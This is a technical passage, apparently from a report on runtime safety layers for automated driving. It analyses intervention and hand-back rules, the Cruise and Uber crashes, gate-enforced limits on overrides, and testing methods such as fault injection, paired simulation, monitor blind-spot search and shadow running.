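*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* uses a different condition for intervening. One network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the original driving model can keep the car safe from its present state. Another estimates whether a correction could bring the car back to a state the original model can handle. A third network starts correcting the trajectory when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and stops when the first rises above 0.9.

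The original model crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. The method made 117 of those 244 safe, but 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that had been safe became unsafe. The paper reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this leaves out the 13 new ones. With those included, the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

The 13 new failures also give a rough idea of how dangerous a false intervention can be. The method intervened in 5.8% of the safe scenarios, or about 85. Without an intervention, the car follows the original model exactly, so if the simulation is repeatable, all 13 failures must be among those 85, a failure rate of roughly one in seven. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that one false intervention in 2,000 causes a crash. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because these scenarios were unusually hazardous and a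 failure includes leaving the drivable area. But the gap is a good reason to measure this risk instead of assuming it is small.

The paper proves that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in a recoverable state. The proof uses exact values, whereas the working system uses the networks' estimates. If the system judges the car unrecoverable before a correction starts, the original model keeps driving, so the method would need a separate emergency fallback for those cases.

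### When stopping is the wrong fallback

One scenario in the same study shows that braking can cause a crash. The car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle pulled out from the side. The original model braked harder, and the two collided. With the corrections, the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and got through with about half a metre to spare. The other vehicle followed its recorded path and could not react, so a human driving it might have avoided the collision. Speeding up towards a red light could also break a red-light policy, so a real layer would need a rule for whether avoiding a collision or obeying the light takes priority.

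A level crossing is a clearer case. Suppose the danger zone is 8 metres long, the car is 4.5 metres long and it is travelling at 10 metres per second when a fault occurs:

| Distance to the crossing | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² | Driving on at 10 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | Stops 3.3 m before it | Stops 11.7 m before it | Clears it after 3.3 s |
| 12 m | Stops on the crossing | Stops 3.7 m before it | Clears it after 2.5 s |
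| 5 m | Stops with its rear on the crossing | Stops on the crossing | Clears it after 1.8 s |

At 5 metres, driving on is the only safe choice of the three, provided that the road beyond the crossing is clear and no train is about to arrive. For any fixed braking level, there is a 12.5-metre stretch of road (the length of the crossing plus the car) where starting to brake would stop the car at least partly on the crossing. Stronger braking moves that stretch but doesn't remove it. At 10 metres per second, the car takes 1.25 seconds to cover the stretch.

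Guardian can't make this distinction, because it receives the vehicle's status, the controller's command and Monitor's report, but no map. Before braking, a better fallback would work out where the car will stop. It could also keep a short, already checked trajectory that ends beyond the crossing, in case the planner fails while the car is crossing.

If a faulty car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, the danger is that another car will hit it from behind. Suppose a driver approaches at 36 metres per second (130 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver needs 162 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 27 metres per second (98 km/h). If the faulty car instead keeps moving at 22 metres per second, the driver needs a gap of only 37 metres to slow to its speed without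 hitting it.

It would therefore be safer to slow down gradually, switch on the hazard lights and leave the fast lane, if enough of the stack still works to change lanes safely. Pulling over needs perception and planning, either of which may have failed. It can also be the wrong action in itself, as the Cruise case in the next section shows.

### Handing control back

If the layer returns control too early, the planner may repeat the mistake and the layer has to step in again. In the red-light example, suppose the layer brakes at 2 metres per second squared whenever v² > 2as, with a = 1.5, and returns control as soon as the condition no longer holds. It starts braking at the six-second point and returns control about 0.3 seconds later. The planner still plans to cross the line, so it returns to gentle braking at 0.6 metres per second squared and breaks the policy again at the next check.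 The car then switches between gentle and firm braking several times a second.

A common remedy is to use a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. If the layer waits until v² ≤ 2as with a = 1.0, it brakes for 1.25 seconds before returning control, and the planner breaks the original condition again about 0.8 seconds later. The switching is slower, but it continues because the planner's trajectory still crosses the line. *Recoverability policy editing* has widely separated thresholds, 0.3 and 0.9, but it still intervened three times within 4.2 seconds in the scenario with the side vehicle, with the last two interventions 0.6 seconds apart.

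The systems covered here differ widely in how they return control:

| System | When the normal planner regains control | What limits rapid switching | Is the last resort checked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo's Guardian | In the next 10 ms cycle after the triggers clear | Nothing in Guardian | No |
| Autoware | When the fault clears, but by default not after an emergency of more than 5 s | The 5 s limit, and an optional setting that prevents any return | It reports success or failure, and usually tries another manoeuvre after a failure |
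| Bansal and colleagues | As soon as a plan satisfies the constraints | No stated rule | Verified in advance, under the assumptions above |
| Tsai and Hariri | As soon as a command passes the check | No stated rule, though longer predictions reduce interventions | No |
| *AutoAgent0* | When the manoeuvre has ended and a normal plan passes the check | It normally finishes a manoeuvre before it reconsiders | Recovery manoeuvres are, but the final braking is not |
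| *Recoverability policy editing* | When the safety estimate rises above 0.9 | Separate thresholds for starting and stopping | It has none |

The rule in *AutoAgent0* for handing control back is the best starting point, because it checks the planner's new plan as well as the car's current state. In the red-light example, the layer would keep control until the planner produced a trajectory that stops at the line. Even so, recovery started about 20 times per kilometre on the difficult test routes, and only 67% of recoveries succeeded. A recovery counted as successful if the manoeuvre finished and normal driving then continued without trouble for five seconds.

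A policy layer could use a similar five-second period as a trial. It would return control to the planner but keep its stricter limits in force, and count the handover as complete only if the planner stayed within them. After two or three failed handovers, it should stop the car somewhere safe and ask for human help instead of trying again.

A policy layer can sensibly wait for several consecutive safe results before it returns control, but delaying an intervention in the same way is dangerous. In the *AutoAgent0* experiments, the layer based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety released the brakes only after three consecutive safe updates. Another layer, which monitored the driving model's uncertainty, intervened only after three consecutive warnings. In one scene, its warning didn't last long enough to trigger an intervention, and the car hit a pedestrian.

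## Preventing unintended overrides and limiting what the layer may change

The fallbacks above help only if the layer steps in for a good reason. But a layer can override a sound decision, or respond to a real problem with the wrong action.

### Why unintended overrides happen

The simplest cause of an unintended override is a false alarm, where the layer reacts to a danger that doesn't exist. A Transport Canada recall notice covers 2023 Ford Escapes whose cruise-control radar may have left the factory misaligned. These cars may detect a nonexistent obstacle and brake suddenly. A software fault had much the same effect in the Tesla recall described earlier.

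False alarms can also depend on the traffic. NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation into driverless taxis from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, citing three reports of crashes involving hard braking. According to NHTSA, one source of the problem was that other road users could follow so closely that the sensors became less precise, and the software could also react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. A false alarm is especially dangerous in close traffic because the follower has little room to stop. Cruise updated its perception, prediction and planning software, and NHTSA closed the case after the company's data showed less hard braking.

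An unintended override can also happen when the layer applies a correct rule to a misread situation. "After a minor side collision, pull over out of traffic" is a sensible rule, but following it is dangerous if the layer has misclassified a frontal collision as a side one and someone is under the car. Preventing this requires better information rather than a rewritten rule, or a further check before the car moves.

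Two protective functions can conflict. For example, a function that suppresses false alarms can interfere with one that brakes for pedestrians. Each works as its designers intended, so testing them separately may not reveal the conflict.

Other overrides are right at first but last too long. NHTSA's 2022 investigation also covered Cruise cars that stopped and stayed there, becoming unexpected obstacles. Even when a stop prevents a collision, the car can cause another if it keeps blocking the lane.

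### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of its root-cause analysis.

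| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
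| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

During the pull-over, the car reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

One part of Cruise's software detected collisions and determined what the car did next. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions but pulled over after many others.

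The software located the impact using tracking data from the moment before it. The pedestrian was by then so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for tracking could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, and the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

A second error then made the car move. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't accept the position.

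Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so a module that looks for failed components, like Apollo's Monitor, would probably have found nothing wrong before the car moved off. The software got the woman's location wrong, but recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed its response, because it already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

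The car stopped pulling over only because another safety function reacted to the wheel speeds. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that without this function, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them reported seeing her thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had stayed still for a few more seconds, they could have told it not to move. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should establish where every vulnerable person is, including underneath it, before it moves.

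Cruise had a reason to clear the lane, since its stranded cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic. But waiting a few seconds would hardly have affected traffic.

Exponent and Koopman also differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that braking had to begin at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the car's lane. It concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But by Exponent's own figures, the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that deadline, so Koopman is right that the car had time to avoid her. The car would have had that extra time if its software had treated the collision in the next lane as a reason to brake. Even braking the moment she landed in its lane would have been just enough, and braking slightly later could still have made the impact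 less severe.

The recall covered the software in 950 cars, and Cruise said that with its update the car would have stayed still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. Over that distance, the chance of at least one such collision is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. A company could therefore drive for years without discovering an override like this one, which is a strong reason to limit in advance what any override can do.

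Cruise's collision software was part of its driving stack, not a separate policy layer. But it applied a rule and replaced the normal plan with its own manoeuvre, as a policy layer might.

### The Uber crash

In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a system did not act when it should have. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system was travelling at about 45 mph at night when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The SUV hit and killed her.

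The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the safety operator in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show. It also found that Uber's poor management of safety risks contributed.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch, the software stopped using her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph.

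Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that changed faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second. During this "action suppression", the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but received no alert when the suppression began.

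Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, though the NTSB doesn't report how many followed needless braking.

When the second was over, the SUV was 0.2 seconds from the woman and travelling at 40.5 mph. The hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not permit hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

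The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

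The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be technically reasonable in a system under development, but it criticized Uber for removing too many other protections. While Uber's system was suppressing its own braking, the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was switched off, and the only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

### How long a layer can afford to wait

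The Cruise car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping because of a wrong reading, and a layer that always acts at once would repeat that mistake. Always confirming a hazard first would repeat the mistake of the Uber car, which waited a full second after detecting a real danger.

How long a layer can wait depends mainly on speed and distance. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, the longest safe delay before it brakes is

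t = (s − v²/2b) / v

where s is the distance to the obstacle, v is the car's speed and b is its braking rate. This ignores the short time that the brakes need to reach full force. At 20 metres per second, with b = 7, a layer can spend 1.07 seconds confirming an obstacle 50 metres away, but only 0.32 seconds if the obstacle is 35 metres away.

The Uber car's fixed one-second delay was dangerous because the system recognised the hazard so late. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's report, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed almost 27 metres to stop. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman at 88 metres. At that distance the car could have waited about three seconds before braking, so a one-second check would have been harmless.

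A stationary car isn't approaching anything, so the formula doesn't limit how long it can wait. The risk of waiting depends on where the car has stopped. On a level crossing it may have to leave quickly, but in an ordinary city lane, waiting ten seconds mostly just blocks traffic. A layer should therefore need much stronger evidence to make a stopped car move after a collision than to make a fast car brake.

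Designers still need to choose a sensible threshold, whatever the timing. In the REDriver tests, a slightly more cautious setting made the layer change many valid plans, and the break-even calculation shows that needless interventions can quickly cancel out the benefit.

### The limits and the failures they answer

Testing will not catch every unintended override, so the layer also needs limits on how much harm an override can do. As with field-level permissions, a separate program, called the gate here, should enforce these limits. Evidence from the two crashes directly supports some of them. The others are based on common software failures, and there is little evidence from real roads about how well the whole set works.

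**A list of permitted values** protects against absurd commands. Suppose a fog policy sets a maximum of 30 km/h, which is 8.3 metres per second. If the layer writes 8.3 into a field that the planner reads in km/h, the car slows to 8.3 km/h in traffic. A gate that accepts only values from 30 to 50 km/h would reject this command. The list should cover actions as well as numbers. For example, it could permit "pull over" except after a collision with an object whose position is uncertain.

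**A maximum change per step** prevents a sudden drop in speed that following drivers can't match. Designers should set it per second, not per software cycle, because a faster computer would loosen a per-cycle limit. They also need **a maximum total change**, because small steps add up. A bug that lowers the speed limit by 1 km/h ten times a second would bring a car from 50 km/h to a standstill in five seconds. The total should cover all policies together. Otherwise, a fog rule and a roadworks rule could each take off 20 km/h and leave the car at 10 km/h.

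**A maximum duration with automatic expiry** ends an override that is still active after the reason for it has gone. The gate runs the timer, so the override ends even if the layer has crashed. Designers have to specify what happens when an override expires. A pull-over that runs out of time should end in a stop, while an expired speed limit should not make the car accelerate suddenly. A manoeuvre also needs a maximum distance and a rule for ending it early. In the Cruise crash, the wheel slipped two seconds before the system triggered a stop.

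**A minimum spacing between interventions** prevents rapid switching and gives people or software time to check the result of one intervention before the next. Cruise's emergency braking and its pull-over were a twentieth of a second apart. With a ten-second minimum, remote staff would have been connected before the car could move. This limit must never delay emergency braking.

**A fixed order of priority** settles conflicts between protective functions, so engineers don't have to switch one off as Uber did. One possible order is emergency braking, staying still after a collision, commands from remote staff, and then policies about speed and lanes. After the crash, Uber and Volvo assigned priority based on the circumstances for cases where both companies' systems request emergency braking. This is more flexible than a fixed order but harder to test. A fixed order needs written exceptions,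 such as one for a car that has had a collision on a level crossing.

**A check that the changed plan is drivable** catches edits like the one in REDriver's worked example, where the positions and speeds contradicted each other. The check should also confirm that the car's path is clear, starting with the space directly around and beneath the car.

**A defined behaviour when the layer fails** prevents a frozen layer from leaving the car half-way through an override. Cruise's scale of "degraded states", which Exponent reproduces, is a useful model because the response grows with the fault:

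1. With a harmless fault, the car finishes its shift.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it accepts stricter driving limits if necessary and returns for repair.
3. If the fault puts its ability to drive at risk, it pulls over.
4. If it loses part of its main driving system, it slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions.
5. If it loses the whole main system, it stops quickly in its lane.

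Such a scale helps only with faults that the software detects. The Cruise car was not in a degraded state before the crash.

### A fog policy with its limits filled in

The table applies these limits to the earlier fog policy on a city road with a 50 km/h speed limit. The numbers are illustrative, and a team would have to test them on its own cars and roads.

| Limit | Setting | What the gate does |
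| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted values | The planner's maximum speed only, from 30 to 50 km/h | Rejects anything else, keeps the last valid limit and reports a fault |
| Change per step | 5 km/h per second downwards, 2 km/h per second upwards | Spreads a larger change over several seconds |
| Total change | 20 km/h for all policies together | Refuses any further reduction |
| Duration | 60 seconds, renewable if a new reading still shows fog; 30 minutes in all unless an operator confirms the fog | Raises the limit gradually if the new reading is clear |
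| Spacing | At least 60 seconds between the start of one reduction and the next | Holds each reduction for the full 60 seconds |
| Priority | Below emergency braking and stop commands, above passenger preferences | Uses the lowest maximum speed requested, and never weakens braking |
| Drivable plan | Braking for this policy stays below 1.5 m/s², and positions match speeds | Asks the planner for a new trajectory |
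| Layer failure | No signal from the layer for 0.5 seconds | Accepts no new values and treats the fog data as missing |

When fog starts, the maximum speed falls from 50 to 30 km/h over four seconds, and the car travels about 44 metres in that time. Suppose a driver 10 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by about 3 metres. If the limit dropped in a single step and the planner braked at 6 metres per second squared to meet it, the driver behind would need a gap of almost 11 metres to avoid a collision, and so would hit the car.

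The spacing rule holds the lower speed limit, so it never blocks a reduction when fog returns. However, a single false fog reading slows the car for a full minute, which makes the journey about 25 seconds longer.

If the fog data is missing, the gate keeps the 30 km/h limit for another 60 seconds and alerts an operator. If nobody can confirm the conditions, the car ends its trip at the next safe stopping place. The same happens after 30 minutes without confirmation, so a sensor stuck on "fog" can't slow the car all day. If the layer fails while no speed reduction is in force, the car can finish its trip but shouldn't start another until the layer works again.

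These limits ensure that a false fog reading can only slow the car for a limited time, not stop it suddenly, though they would not detect that the reading is false.

### When a limit blocks an emergency intervention

One objection to these limits is that an emergency may require a large, sudden change that they forbid. In the Uber crash, for example, the SUV would have had to brake at about 8.4 metres per second squared to stop within the 22 metres available. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the police estimated that the car could average about 9 on that road.

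The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered even more. The next table gives rough impact speeds for a car that starts to brake as soon as it recognises the emergency. The calculation assumes the brakes respond instantly and the woman is still in the car's path.

| Design | Impact speed |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, with Uber's original limits (5 m/s³ and 7 m/s²) | 31 mph |
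| No delay, with faster build-up (20 m/s³ and 7 m/s²) | 22 mph |
| No delay, faster build-up and harder braking (20 m/s³ and 9 m/s²) | 13 mph |

Removing the delay would therefore have helped, but the original limits would still have allowed a serious impact. The benefit of earlier braking could be larger than the table shows, because a slower car gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way. That is how Volvo's system avoided the woman in most of its simulations.

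A gate could apply as much of an emergency action as the limit allows, instead of rejecting it. In the second row, even weak braking would have taken 8 mph off the impact speed. This works for braking, because some braking is usually better than none, but not for steering, where half a swerve may leave the car in the path of both the obstacle and the traffic beside it.

Designers can also set wider limits for emergencies. After the crash, Uber removed the delay in stages, raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so its experience is not enough to tell how often the new settings would cause needless braking on faster roads.

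Another option is to leave emergencies to a separate system, such as the car's factory emergency braking, and keep tight limits on the policy layer. Volvo's simulations support this option, as does a closed-course test in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that its self-driving system and Volvo's braking could both stay on. A separate system also has limits, since Volvo designed its pedestrian braking for speeds up to 43 mph, about how fast the SUV was travelling.

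The weakest solution is to rely on a human to act when the limits prevent the layer from acting. Uber relied on its operator in this way, and in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the operator looked up about one second before impact.

The best compromise is to lift the tight limits only for braking to a stop and staying there. Even this exemption needs a strict trigger, such as agreement between two independent sensors within the time the formula allows, because a false emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. The exemption should not cover pulling over, swerving or accelerating. Cruise's pull-over was a safety response, and it made the injuries worse. A layer limited this way can't drive a car off a level crossing, so the planner has to do that, or the car has to follow a trajectory checked in advance.

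## Testing the layer and managing changes after release

Limits reduce the harm a bad override can do, but a team still has to find out how often the layer goes wrong, before release and after each change. The team needs several checks because each one misses different problems.

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | The layer follows its policies for every input in the model | Whether the inputs are true or the policies sensible |
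| Fault injection | How the layer reacts to faults that engineers thought of | How often those faults occur |
| Paired simulation runs | Which outcomes the layer improves and which it makes worse | Effects that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Search for blind spots | Situations that a monitor misjudges | Whether others remain |
| Shadow running | How often the layer would intervene in real traffic | How traffic would respond |
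| Staged release | Problems with real interventions, while few cars have the new version | Rare problems, until those cars have driven far enough |

### What a proof assumes

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues) describes a layer built for a 2025 case study in which an AI agent drives on a simulated motorway. In each cycle, the agent chooses to speed up, slow down, carry on or change lanes, and the layer can replace that choice. The layer's policies are written as an abstract state machine, a model that applies a set of if-then rules to stored data at every step. The layer runs this model directly during the drive, so nobody has to translate the proven rules into separate code and risk a mistake.

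Before the simulation, the researchers used a model checker, a program that determines whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. It proved three properties of a single-lane version:

- If the gap to the car in front is no larger than the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the layer slows the car.
- If the gap is much larger than that, for example by 70%, the layer speeds the car up.
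- In between, the layer passes on the agent's own choice.

These properties repeat the rules almost word for word. The proof therefore rules out mistakes such as two rules interfering with each other, but it doesn't show that the car will avoid a crash. The second property could even be harmful, because it requires the layer to speed the car up again when the agent slows down for something the layer can't detect.

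The proof also assumes the measured gap is correct. In the simulator, the layer receives data on only the four closest vehicles ahead, up to 200 metres away, and the required safe distance can exceed 200 metres. If the layer detects no car in front, it does nothing. It also treats the right-hand lane as free if it would detect no vehicle ahead there, so it ignores any car approaching from behind in that lane.

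One of these assumptions failed in a test with three lanes and one decision per second. The four closest vehicles did not include the nearest car in the agent's own lane until the agent was overtaking another vehicle, which was too late to prevent a crash. The rules worked as proved, but the data they used had left out the nearest car in the lane.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, from June 2026, has a more ambitious proof. Its enforcer corrects an adaptive cruise controller's commands to keep the car more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It can suppress, delay or insert commands, and can act between the controller's one-second updates. The proof shows that the enforcer's output never breaks the policy if the model describes the motion correctly and every permitted state has at least one available action that leads to another permitted state.

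The cruise-control model assumes that the car in front drives at a constant 50 km/h. The researchers base its rules on a curve of the highest safe speed at each distance:

v² = v_f² + 2b(d − 10)

Here v_f is the speed of the car in front, b is the following car's braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, and d is the gap. At a gap of 70 metres, the curve allows a speed of 30.2 metres per second. Suppose the car in front then brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared. Even if the following car responds instantly, it stops 6 metres behind, which breaks the policy. If it responds after half a second, it hits the other car at about 38 km/h.

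The paper leaves noisy sensors to future work and demonstrates the enforcer on a single 15-second sequence of commands. It shows that enforcement between updates is possible and takes under 5 milliseconds per command on average, but a real car would need a model in which the car in front can brake.

Designers should list every assumption of a proof next to its result and state how each one will be checked. The layer can monitor some assumptions while the car drives. For example, if the proof requires the car in front to keep a constant speed, the layer can detect when that car brakes and switch to a more cautious policy. Other assumptions, such as the number of vehicles the layer can track, have to be tested.

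### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. For a policy layer, the most useful faults to inject are in the messages it reads, because these produce the old and inconsistent values described earlier. The tests below are for the red-light policy. The expected responses are design choices, not results from a study.

| Fault | How to inject it | What the layer should do |
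| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Hold back traffic-light messages by 50 to 1,000 milliseconds | Treat the colour as unknown once it is too old |
| Drop | Delete one message, then ten in a row | Tolerate the single loss, but not the long gap |
| Freeze | Keep sending "green" with new timestamps after the light has changed | Detect the conflict with a second source, if there is one |
| Reorder | Deliver "yellow" before an older "green" | Ignore the older message |
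| Contradict | Move the stop line in the map 5 metres away from where the camera detects it | Use the nearer line and report the conflict |
| Restart | Stop and restart the layer while it is slowing the car | Discard old commands but keep active limits until it has new data |

Freezing is the hardest of these faults to detect, because the timestamps and counters look normal. A layer with only one source for the colour will fail this test, and the team must then decide whether to add a second source or accept the risk.

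The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. In the earlier red-light example, a car that starts to brake at the six-second point must decelerate at 1.6 metres per second squared to stop at the line. If the car holds its speed for half a second first, the required deceleration rises to 2.3, and after a full second to 4.2. The same delay would hardly matter 40 metres from the line. Engineers should therefore repeat each fault at many points along the approach. Six faults, each tested with ten durations and 20 starting points, make 1,200 runs per scenario, which is practical in simulation but not on a test track.

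The gate that enforces the layer's limits needs the same testing. To test it, engineers can make the layer write a speed in the wrong unit, repeat a command long after it should have expired, or stop responding halfway through an override. If the gate lets any of these faults through, it is not enforcing the limits.

### Running each scenario with and without the layer

In a paired test, engineers run each simulated scenario twice, once with the layer and once without, and count how many scenarios the layer improved and how many it made worse. Comparing only the total number of safe scenarios can hide the ones it made worse. In the trajectory-correction study covered earlier, 117 unsafe scenarios became safe and 13 safe ones became unsafe, but the totals would show only a net gain of 104 safe scenarios.

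Comparing a run with the layer to a run without it is only fair if the two would otherwise end the same way, and driving stacks often behave differently when the same scenario is repeated. In the REDriver tests, Apollo without the layer obeyed the traffic-light law in 40 of 100 runs at one junction. If those runs were independent, two runs without the layer would differ in whether they obeyed the law 48% of the time. A team should first run each scenario several times without the layer to measure how much the results vary.

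Totals can also overstate a layer's benefit. Bombarda and colleagues counted 210 crashes in 400 runs without their layer and one in 800 runs with it, but 200 of the 210 involved an agent trained to crash. The improvement for the ordinary agent was still clear but much smaller, from 10 crashes in 200 runs without the layer to none in 400 with it.

The researchers also report that the car stopped crashing once it made two decisions per second instead of one. Their explanation that the layer could react sooner to a car that suddenly appeared is plausible, but the crash counts alone are weak evidence that the faster rate is safer. There was one crash in 50 runs at the slower rate and none in 100 at the faster rate. If the two rates were equally dangerous, a single crash would have a one-in-three chance of falling among the slower runs.

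Engineers should measure more than crashes. On a single lane, the ordinary agent never crashed without the layer, yet versions of the layer changed between 15% and 40% of its decisions. The most cautious version had a perfect safety record with this agent, but the car covered only about 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with nearly a kilometre without the layer. At one decision per second, a policy meant to keep the car in the right-hand lane reduced the distance the ordinary agent drove there from 1.79 to 1.34 kilometres per run. This happened because the layer moved the car over only when it detected that the lane ahead was completely free.

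### Searching for a monitor's blind spots

Engineers tend to test the situations they have already thought of. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) automates the search for other situations. Its monitor is a small neural network that reads messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates the risk of a crash in the next three seconds. Each estimate takes about 6 milliseconds. The monitor issues warnings but does not intervene.

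The search starts from a scenario that the simulator has already run, such as a car cutting in on a motorway. It changes details such as speeds and starting positions, runs the new version and compares the monitor's estimates with what happened. It is more likely to try similar scenarios next if the monitor's errors were large or uneven, and more likely to pick a random scenario elsewhere if it has already tried many like it. After every ten new scenarios, the researchers retrain the monitor on everything collected so far.

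They compared five rounds of this search with two alternatives on the same budget: random scenarios, and a method that looks for crashes whether or not the monitor predicts them. The table gives the share of dangerous moments each monitor detected when its threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of safe moments. The "hard" columns cover only crashes the original monitor missed.

| Monitor | Motorway | Junction | Motorway, hard | Junction, hard |
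| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17.6% | 54.3% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Retrained on random scenarios | 21.6% | 52.8% | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| Retrained on crash-seeking scenarios | 20.5% | 53.8% | 10.3% | 7.4% |
| Retrained with EvoEye's search | 22.0% | 55.8% | 13.9% | 11.5% |

In the first two columns, EvoEye's lead over random scenarios is too small to be good evidence that a targeted search helps, because training the original monitor three times gave results with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The hard cases are better evidence, although the improved monitor still misses most dangerous moments in them.

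Another weakness of the search is that it scores each scenario by the monitor's average error over the whole run. A motorway run lasts about 550 frames on average, and about 59 of them fall in the last three seconds before a crash. If the monitor misses a crash completely in a run of that length but is otherwise perfect, the average error is only about 0.11. A safe run in which the monitor always estimates the risk at 15% scores 0.15, so the search ranks it as the worse failure. Scoring missed crashes separately would avoid this.

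If the monitor raised false alarms at 1% of safe moments, it would produce about 100,000 false frames over 10,000 kilometres. At 20 metres per second, a car takes about 139 hours to drive that distance, which is 10 million frames at the simulation's rate of about 20 per second. Many of the false frames would belong to the same event, and ordinary driving is less hazardous than these scenarios, so the real rate could be far lower, but it would still have to fall a great deal further before the monitor could trigger the brakes.

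Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's own perception in the loop, which makes their test more realistic than many in this field, but they tested only one stack in two types of scenario, all in simulation. Their search method is more useful to a designer than their monitor. A team could use the same approach to find scenarios in which a written rule triggers needlessly or fails to trigger when it should, and then revise the rule by hand.

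### Shadow running

In shadow running, the layer runs in real cars on real roads and decides what it would do, but changes nothing. This is the safest way to find out how often it would intervene. It also tests the layer with real sensor noise, real delays and the car's own computer.

Engineers still have to judge which of those interventions were false. If the layer would have braked but the car drove on safely, the layer may have been wrong, or another driver may have made room. Reviewers therefore need the recording as well as the outcome, and they should judge a sample without seeing the layer's output.

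Shadow running can't show how traffic responds to an intervention, because the layer's decisions aren't carried out. If the layer decides to brake, the car doesn't slow down and its brake lights stay off, so the driver behind has nothing to react to. The logs can show that the driver behind was only 10 metres away, but not whether that driver would have stopped in time.

Almost as soon as the layer decides to intervene, the recording also stops showing what would have happened. If the car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, after two seconds it would have been 6 metres further back and 6 metres per second slower than in the recording. The layer's later decisions are based on a situation that its own braking would have changed. Engineers should therefore count a series of alarms as one event and treat only the first decision as reliable.

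Shadow running also leaves the layer's output path untested. A missing permission, a wrong unit or a smoother that erases the correction would have no effect until the layer went live. A team can test that path on a closed track, with a second vehicle following at different distances. It can estimate how other drivers would react to braking by using a simulator that models their responses, as long as measurements from real roads support the model. After that, only real interventions can provide the remaining evidence, so the first ones should be gentle, such as a small reduction in speed.

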